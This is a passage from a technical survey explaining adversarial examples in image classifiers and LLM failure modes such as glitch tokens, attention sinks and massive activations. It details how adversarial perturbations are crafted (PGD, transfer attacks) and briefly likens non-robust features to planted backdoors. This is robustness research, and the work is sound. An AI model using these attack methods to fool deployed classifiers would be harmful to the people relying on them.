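Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the attack. In the two-input example, setting $1/\lambda = 0.1$ changes the weights from 1 and 40 to about 0.84 and 0.85. Photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions, so the formulas don't predict how vulnerable a real classifier will be. They do show how a network can be nearly optimal for its data and still be fooled by changes a person wouldn't notice.

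### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training, the main practical remedy, is older than this explanation. It attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method for this and cut a digit classifier's error rate under that attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of similar size left the error rate near 90 percent. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger changes, networks trained against this one-step attack learned to recognize the particular images it produced but had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

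They stated the goal as a game between the attacker and the network:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

The attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. Finding the true maximum is infeasible, so "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size and returns any pixel that has changed too much to the limit. For several images, the paper ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered images with nearly the same loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't find changes with much higher loss.

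On CIFAR-10, their network was 45.8 percent accurate under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent after standard training. Small networks did worse, and some gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although standard training worked for them. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, adversarial training makes non-robust features unhelpful, so the network loses some of the information it would otherwise use.

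Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it is for a simple artificial dataset. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in standard image datasets, pictures from different classes are almost never close enough for a permitted change to turn one into the other. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images should therefore exist, and the loss would come from training methods that don't find it. Both findings can be true, since a proof about one artificial dataset doesn't settle the matter for photographs.

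### How far more computing power can go

Progress since 2017 has been slow, even on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 to 71 percent in six years, and that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps standard training.

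Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.7 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Their network was right on 93.7 percent of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifiers approach 100 percent. It trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generative model. They had first trained many smaller networks and fitted the loss to

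$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, two of which depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula correctly indicated that earlier record attempts had used networks that were too large and too little data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, beat the previous 267-million-weight design by about one percentage point for the same training cost.

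The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. It implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 percent, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest training run in the study, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they don't support the hope that scale alone will solve the problem.

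To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. However, only three researchers were tested, and the attack had been designed to fool the network rather than people.

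The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or created a convincing picture of something else. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. That fits the non-robust feature account, since an attacker has to change what people see to fool a network that relies on visible features. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent, so a gap of 17 points remains even on images that people can still recognize.

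## Do non-robust features account for all adversarial examples?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that a new network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from the patterns that a standard attack adds to images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool a network but don't help a new network learn to classify such photographs.

An attack that turns a dog into a plane may pick up something true about planes. Photographs of planes usually have a blue background, so the gradient may make the dog picture slightly bluer. To keep such traces out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and minimized

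$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $f_i$ are the other ten and $y$ is the true label. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks right. With changes of up to 8/255 per input, the resulting images fooled $f$ 98.6 percent of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. Ordinary PGD images fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time.

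Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on ordinary adversarial images gave test photographs their correct label 23.7 percent of the time. A network trained on his images did so 2.5 percent of the time and gave the shifted label 75.9 percent of the time, so it had learned only from the content people see in the images. His changes to the images exploited defects in one set of weights.

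He also found adversarial examples in a case where the data seem to contain no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10 percent had the wrong label. Pixels ranged from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after a deep network was trained to fit 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

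Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argued that fixing bugs won't end the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's images strengthen the link between transfer and useful features, because networks learned nothing useful from the images that didn't transfer. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it is a weaker claim than the original abstract's statement that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features.

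Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same value on every real image but a different value on slightly altered versions of those images. That function counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Every dataset therefore has such features, and the definition alone gives no information about a particular dataset.

### Features that only classifiers use

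*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. It compared supervised training on CIFAR-10 with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image alike; masked modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise. The training images contained either the robust or the non-robust features of an existing classifier. A linear classifier then predicted the class from each network's learned representations. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy reached when the network was trained on the original images.

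| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 88 | 91 |
| Contrastive learning | 79 | 43 |
| Masked modelling | 90 | 31 |
| Diffusion | 83 | 51 |

The paper compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a classifier will associate it with a class. It also finds that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

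These results don't refute the finding that non-robust features predict labels on new photographs. The test also puts those features at a disadvantage, because the non-robust images show the visible content of unrelated pictures. A network trained to reconstruct pictures mostly learns their visible content, since reproducing faint patterns improves the reconstruction little. But the results do count against the idea that non-robust features are information in the data that any good learner would pick up. The transfer results are stronger evidence against that idea, because networks trained on the same photographs should share their weaknesses if the photographs alone determined them.

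The paper's other claim is that robust features don't make a network robust either, but the numbers supporting it are less stable. In an early version, a network trained on a robust dataset was right 3.7 percent of the time under AutoAttack with changes of length 0.5. The later version gives 18.9 percent and notes that the choice of data augmentation (random flips, crops and similar edits during training) makes a large difference.

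### Sorting adversarial examples

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, the next question is how common each is. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. For an original image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, they computed

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

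Here $\bar f$ is the copies' average output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other copies' outputs change about as much as they would for a real change of class. A score near 0 means the change affects only the attacked network, and the paper calls such an example an adversarial bug.

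On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64 percent of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each input could change by up to 1/255. The share fell to 40 percent at 3/255, 15 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255. Attacks that make very small changes therefore mostly exploit defects of one network, while those that make larger changes mostly exploit patterns that all the copies have learned. In an adversarially trained network, 37 percent of successful attacks still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share did not drop to 3.5 percent until 32/255.

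The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range instead of two separate kinds. But a different test supports the distinction. The team took images altered by up to 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95 percent of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 4 percent of the time, and 86 percent returned to the original label. A network trained with these changes should learn features that remain detectable after them, so an effect that disappears when the image is rotated slightly probably doesn't come from such a feature.

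A further experiment reduced adversarial bugs without making the shared features more robust. Because the loss around these bugs changed steeply with small changes to the pixels, Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64 to 28 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. But the average length of the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

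Bugs don't explain why training on a robust dataset protects so much less than adversarial training. Only about 10 percent of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.1, so most used shared features. When the team used this network to build a second "robust" dataset, the images looked like those built with an ordinary network. Non-robust features had come back, apparently because the images alone don't determine which features a network extracts from them.

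We can't tell from a high score on the ensemble measure whether a pattern is a property of the data or of how such networks process data, because all the copies in the ensemble share an architecture, a dataset and a training method.

### Artefacts that carry information

The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that non-robust features may be artefacts, something between bugs and features, produced jointly by regularities in the world and the network's processing. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact of the way light interacts with the lens. It isn't part of the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. If non-robust features are similar, discarding them would waste information, but trusting them without knowing how they arise would be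 risky.

This proposal fits the later results well. An artefact of supervised training could predict labels and transfer between classifiers, yet be of little use to a network trained to fill in missing patches. The proposal doesn't explain how the processing produces the artefact, but superposition is one possible explanation.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions. To store three features, a network can space their unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees, so that the cosine between any two is −1/2. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activations are $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$, and reading off the first feature gives

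$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac12(a_2 + a_3)$$

This causes little error when the features rarely occur together, because $a_2$ and $a_3$ are then usually zero. But an attacker can raise both. Suppose $a_1$ is 0.8 and the next layer responds to readings above 0.5. Raising $a_2$ and $a_3$ from 0 to 0.4 lowers the reading to 0.4, so the next layer stops responding even though $a_1$ has not changed.

The arrangement of the vectors matters as well as how crowded they are. When they are 120 degrees apart, $a_3$ lowers the readings of the first two features equally, so it can't change which is larger. If they point at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the first reading is $a_1 - a_3$ and the second is $a_2$. With strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, a network that picks the highest reading picks the first class. Raising $a_3$ to 0.2 makes it pick the second, even though the input still contains more evidence for the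 first.

Tiny changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large change in one feature's reading. If a feature has a cosine of 0.1 with 1,000 others, changing each of those by 0.01 can shift its reading by 1. Small changes add up the same way in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, but superposition also explains why a network would be sensitive to so many irrelevant inputs.

### From toy models to image classifiers

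Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability mostly rose too, though it dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of models, the robust model had about half as much interference as the other.

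In real models, Gorton and Lewis had evidence only that making a model more robust reduces superposition. They applied sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a small number of active features, to ResNet18 image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers' activations more accurately, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it directly. Nobody has a reliable way to change superposition in a real model without changing other things, so Gorton and Lewis couldn't test whether reducing it would make ResNet18 robust.

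Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, who first released their work in 2025, derived the best attack for a two-layer linear network. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the change should be proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and each $w$ is the direction that reads out a class. In trained toy networks, the changes that PGD found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

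The team also added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and tested them on real photographs. For each attack, they compared its effects on the uninvolved classes with those predicted from the geometry of the output weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay compressed the activations into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. So interference in the last layer shapes attacks on real classifiers when that layer has few dimensions relative to the number of classes, but it predicts little about attacks on a classifier with mild weight decay and no narrow layer. Earlier layers may also have superposition, which this test didn't measure.

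Superposition offers another explanation for transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to separate networks learning the same fragile predictors of each class. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data lead separate networks to arrange their features in the same way, so the same combination of inputs interferes in each. In their toy networks, attacks transferred 5 percent of the time when the input features were uncorrelated, 33 percent when they were correlated in pairs, and 98 percent when one overall pattern linked them all. Both explanations trace transfer to the data, but under superposition the adversarial change needn't contain anything that predicts the target class. That makes it harder to explain why a network trained on mislabelled adversarial images learns the real classes. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks encode combinations of useful circuits,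 but they didn't test this.

### Averaging during training

Networks can also become vulnerable when they have enough room to represent features separately. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data with $k$ clusters, half in each of two classes. The cluster centres are perpendicular and have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. They proved that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained by gradient descent from small starting weights, each neuron learns roughly the average of its class's cluster centres. A network with separate neurons for separate clusters would be far more robust.

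The reason is geometric. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, and let a neuron's weights be the sum $w$ of its 50 centres. At any one centre, $w \cdot x$ is 10,000. Since $w$ has length about 707, moving the input 10,000/707, or about 14, in the direction opposite to $w$ reduces $w \cdot x$ to zero by subtracting a little of all 50 centres. If a neuron detects only one cluster, its weights have length 100, so the same attack must move the input a distance of 100. In general, averaging shrinks the safe distance from the order of $\sqrt d$ to the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$.

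Li and colleagues also proved that training on cluster labels instead of the two class labels restores the best possible robustness. In the setting they analysed, each cluster centre is a robust feature, and training on the class labels combines these features into a fragile one. They report that more detailed labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well.

A related proof attributes adversarial examples more to the data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) assumes that each image has a few patches with strong, robust features and many with weak, non-robust ones. Under this assumption, a network learns mainly the weak features in standard training because there are so many of them, and adversarial training shifts learning towards the strong ones. Both proofs concern two-layer networks and idealized data.

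### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Nakkiran's images show that non-robust features don't account for all adversarial examples. The other explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different stages: which features are in the data, which of those the network learns through gradient descent, and how it stores them. They conflict over which stage matters most in ordinary classifiers, and over whether an attack has to add something that predicts the target class.

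CIFAR-100 could be used to compare these explanations directly, since its 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. A researcher could train one network on the 20 groups and another on all 100 classes, give both a 20-dimensional layer before the output, and score both on the 20 groups. If averaging is the main cause, the network trained on 100 classes should withstand larger changes to the images. If superposition in that layer is the main cause, the same network should be easier to fool, because it has to fit five classes into each dimension, and widening the layer to 100 dimensions should help. If fragile patterns in the photographs matter most, neither the choice of labels nor the width should make much difference, and a new network trained on adversarial images from either network should still learn the real classes.

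## Why did a few odd tokens make language models break down?

In 2023, some language models malfunctioned when given a single odd token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident. While looking for prompts that lead a model to a chosen answer, they had sorted the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters. To see what each cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same strange strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

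A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". A GPT-3 model called davinci-instruct-beta said it couldn't hear, spelled out nonsense words, gave a different odd token, or insulted the user. When they asked it to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half. They had set the model to always choose the most probable token, so its answer should never have varied. They guess that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest.

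Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that ChatGPT could not repeat reliably. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, make something up or produce abusive text. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT seemed to handle the strings normally, though older models still did not. Researchers now call such strings glitch tokens.

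### How a vocabulary gets unused entries

GPT models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, which for English text are mostly letters and punctuation marks. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair with that token throughout the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

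A long string gets its own token if it occurs often enough, even if it means nothing to most readers. Several glitch tokens were usernames. The algorithm also keeps every intermediate string in the vocabulary. If a collection contains "abc" a thousand times and never "ab" alone, the algorithm may first merge "a" and "b", then "ab" and "c". Every "abc" then becomes one token, and "ab" stays in the vocabulary unused. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is entry 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42,090, so the first was probably a step towards the second.

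Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and they may use different text for each step. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary included Reddit threads, game logs and back-end text from shopping sites, and that OpenAI left much of this out of the training data. The model would then have had an embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" but almost no training examples containing it.

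### The centre of the cloud and the convex hull

Many of the odd tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest. Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why this should happen or why it should matter.

A reader of their post proposed a geometric reason why a model might be unable to output such a token. The model computes the logit of token $i$ as $h \cdot e_i$, where $h$ is its final state and $e_i$ is the token's output embedding. Suppose that $e_0$ lies inside the convex hull of the other embeddings, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Then $e_0$ is a weighted average of them, $e_0 = \sum_i a_i e_i$, where the weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Its logit is the same average of their logits:

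$$h \cdot e_0 = \sum_i a_i \, (h \cdot e_i) \le \max_i \, (h \cdot e_i)$$

An average can equal the largest of its terms only if all the terms are equal. For a point strictly inside the hull, that happens only when $h$ is zero. Otherwise, some outer token has a higher logit, so a model that always picks the top token never picks the inner one.

For example, suppose four tokens are at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fifth is at (0.5, 0). The fifth is an average of the corners with weights of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. If $h$ is (3, 1), the corners have logits of 4, 2, −2 and −4, and the fifth token has 1.5. The direction of $h$ determines which corner has the highest logit, but the fifth token never has it.

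The proof is correct, but it's less clear that it describes the glitch tokens. The same reader drew 3 million random directions for $h$ and recorded which of GPT-J's token embeddings scored highest in each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest. These included 85 of the 133 weird tokens, but also 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks that language models output all the time. So a token that never scores highest in millions of random directions can still do so in the states that a real model produces. GPT-J also adds a fixed number to each token's logit, which can raise an inner token's logit above those of the outer ones.

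### One table or two

Another commenter pointed out that the position of a glitch token depends on whether the model uses the same table of embeddings to read tokens and to score them as outputs. GPT-2 uses one table for both, which is called tying the embeddings, while GPT-J has two separate tables.

The two jobs give an unused token very different training. When token $i$ is not the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output embedding is

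$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = p_i \, h$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave it. Each update therefore lowers the token's logit in similar states. A token that never appears in the text is wrong at every step, so training keeps pushing its output embedding away from the average final state, and it pushes all such tokens in the same direction. The input embedding of an absent token gets no gradient at all. It stays at its small random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay.

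This would explain why the odd tokens gathered near the centre in GPT-J, where training had left their entries in the input table unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, which uses one table for both input and output, they tended to lie as far from the centre as possible. Closeness to the centre is therefore a side effect of missing training in some models and can't be the general cause of the failure. When a glitch token appears in a prompt, the layers receive a vector they were never trained to handle, and to repeat the token, the model must produce an output that training has suppressed. This account doesn't explain why the answer was "distribute" or an insult.

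### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

If missing training is the cause, the weights should show which tokens will fail. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested this on 24 models. For models with separate input and output embedding tables, they ranked tokens by the length of their input embeddings, since tokens absent from training should have short ones. For models with one shared table, they averaged the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and ranked the others by how closely their embeddings matched the direction of that average.

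They then tested the top 2 percent of each ranking with three repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next, for example by repeating it many times. They counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent in all three. All the models had such tokens, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo could test the indicators more strictly on OLMo, an open model, because its training data is published. The indicators correlated with how often each token had appeared in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with nearly every token in its vocabulary, 191 failed. Of those, 175 were in the 2 percent that the indicators ranked as most likely to fail, compared with about four expected in a random 2 percent.

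Models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different text provide a natural experiment. GPT-NeoX has a vocabulary built from the same text collection it was trained on.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 | 993 |

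In both groups, the models that borrowed the vocabulary had more under-trained tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is consistent with the training counts.

Besides usernames and leftover fragments, the confirmed tokens included archaic Chinese characters and long words in languages that were rare in the training data. Some tokens can never occur, such as bytes that the standard text encoding doesn't use. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 emoji tokens that no text could produce. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, a few long tokens each came from a single document. One of these documents repeated a run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

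Google's Gemma team released a fix for tokens that Land and Bartolo had reported as unreachable. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have changed vocabularies for other reasons. Strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, and GPT-4o has a new, larger vocabulary, though it contains new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, check that every token can be turned into text and back unchanged, and look for under-trained tokens after a small test run. Their survey ends in 2024, so it does not show how common glitch tokens are in models from 2025 and 2026. Any new model that reuses an old vocabulary keeps its odd entries, though training text that better matches the vocabulary can make them harmless.

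### A collapse when the first words disappear

Another failure involved the first few tokens in a model's context. To generate text, a model stores the keys and values of all previous tokens, and in a long conversation these fill up the memory. A sliding window saves memory by keeping only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models broke down as soon as the first tokens left the window.

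They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, the perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the first four tokens helped because of their position rather than their meaning.

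Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. The head must therefore put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Training makes it put the surplus on a token that does little harm, which they call an attention sink. The first token works well because every later position can attend to it. Suppose it takes 90 percent of a head's weight and has a value vector near zero. Removing that token multiplies all the other weights by ten, so the head adds ten times as much to the residual stream as the later layers were trained on.

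They tested the account by training three small models, one of which had an extra learned token at the start of every text, meant to serve as the sink. In the sliding-window test, this model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only that token kept. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token kept and needed two to reach 18.05. The effect is small but in the predicted direction.

### Enormous activations that act as constants

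*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) found that a few enormous activations make the sinks attract attention. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were enormous, and the largest was around 2,600, more than 10,000 times the median. These activations always occurred in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

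Llama-2-13B had only two of these unusually large activations. Setting both to zero in one early layer raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. Replacing the two with their averages over many texts left perplexity at 4.88. The model therefore needs these activations, but they work like a constant offset and don't store anything about the text.

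Each layer rescales the residual stream before computing attention. When two entries dwarf the rest, the rescaled vector is almost the same whatever the token is, so its key and value are nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues reasoned that a model wouldn't need this trick if each head had a constant key $k'$ and value $v'$ of its own:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_{ij}} v_j + e^{z'_i} v'}{\sum_j e^{z_{ij}} + e^{z'_i}}, \qquad z'_i = \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt d}$$

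Here $z_{ij}$ are the usual attention scores and $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. A GPT-2 model trained with this change performed as well as an ordinary one and had no massive activations. The change was tested only at that small scale.

### Registers in vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) meanwhile reported a similar oddity in image models. In DINOv2, a large model, about 2 percent of the image patches had much longer activation vectors than the rest. Most of these outliers were in plain background areas. Probes located normal patches correctly 42 percent of the time, but outliers only 23 percent of the time. In a test with aircraft, however, probes identified the whole image with 79 percent accuracy from outliers and 17 percent from normal patches. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches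 to store information about the whole image.

They gave the model a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to use instead. The outlier patches disappeared, and DINOv2 became much better at locating objects without labels, with its score on one benchmark rising from 35 to 55 percent. Another model, OpenCLIP, also lost its outliers but got slightly worse at the same task.

Sun and colleagues disputed the explanation. In versions of DINOv2 trained with registers, they replaced every register's activations in every layer with their averages over many images. Registers with fixed contents can't carry information about a particular image, yet accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 86.3 to 86.2 percent in one model. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. But Darcet and colleagues had probed patches in models without registers, and Sun and colleagues tested only classification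 in models with them, so the outliers may still do more than provide a constant. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates registers in a model that lacks them by editing the neurons that create the outliers.

### Why models fail to repeat one word many times

Attention sinks also explained a seemingly separate failure. When users asked ChatGPT and other models to repeat one word over and over, the models eventually produced unrelated text instead. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the way a model detects the first token.

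In Llama-2, heads in the first layer attend mostly to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so the heads' output for it differs from their output for other tokens. A neuron in the next layer responds to this difference by writing very large values into the residual stream, which creates the attention sink.

A long run of one word defeats this test. Suppose $k$ different tokens with average value $\bar v$ come before $n$ copies of a word with value $v$, and all the scores are equal. The head's output is then

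$$\frac{k \bar v + n v}{k + n}$$

With 10 tokens before 1,000 copies, the earlier tokens contribute only 1 percent of the output. The output is therefore almost exactly $v$, which is what the word would produce if it stood alone at the start of a text. The neuron then fires for the repeated words too, and they become false sinks. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1, 1,000 in Llama-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3.

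Setting these neurons to zero greatly reduced the enormous values at both the first token and the repeated ones. Yona and colleagues then tried a gentler edit, holding a neuron at its normal level everywhere except the first position. In their example, the edited model kept repeating the word. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of the three models tested. The researchers didn't measure how often the edit works. Some words, such as "dust", never create false sinks in Llama-2.

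*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) narrows the origin of the enormous values to a single entry in the input of one MLP. In many current models, an MLP multiplies together two functions of its input. When one entry dominates the input, both functions grow with it, so the output grows roughly as the square of that entry.

### Letting a head do nothing

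If sinks exist because a head can't attend to nothing, they should disappear once the head has another way to output almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gates between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, much like those in an LSTM. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

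They also tried a gate that could only vary between 0.5 and 1, so it could never silence a head. The first token then received 45.1 percent of the attention, almost as much as without a gate. This supports the softmax account well, because the two gates differ only in whether they can silence a head. Gating the value vectors instead cut the peak activations to 125 but left 29.7 percent of attention on the first token. So enormous activations are one way to make a sink, but a model can have sinks without them.

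Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 1.7-billion-parameter model diverged without gates and trained well with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors, but they did not test this separately from the gate's other effects.

### Why one anomaly led further than the other

Both failures were discovered when a model was given input that its training had not covered, either a token it had hardly seen or a text without a beginning. A glitch token fails because one row of a table is poorly trained, and the rest of the model hardly depends on that row. This explanation predicts which other tokens will fail in many models, but it reveals little about how those models handle ordinary text. Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a better vocabulary, so they have little reason to study it further.

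Removing the first tokens disrupted a mechanism that attention heads in most layers use on almost every text. The softmax causes this mechanism and is part of nearly every transformer, so people working on long conversations, image models and training stability all ran into it. Engineers had another reason to remove the enormous activations, which make models harder to compress into low-precision numbers.

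The sink account still makes few numerical predictions. Removing the first tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from about 10 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12 to 18. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches of images. Nobody has derived from the softmax alone which models will develop massive activations.

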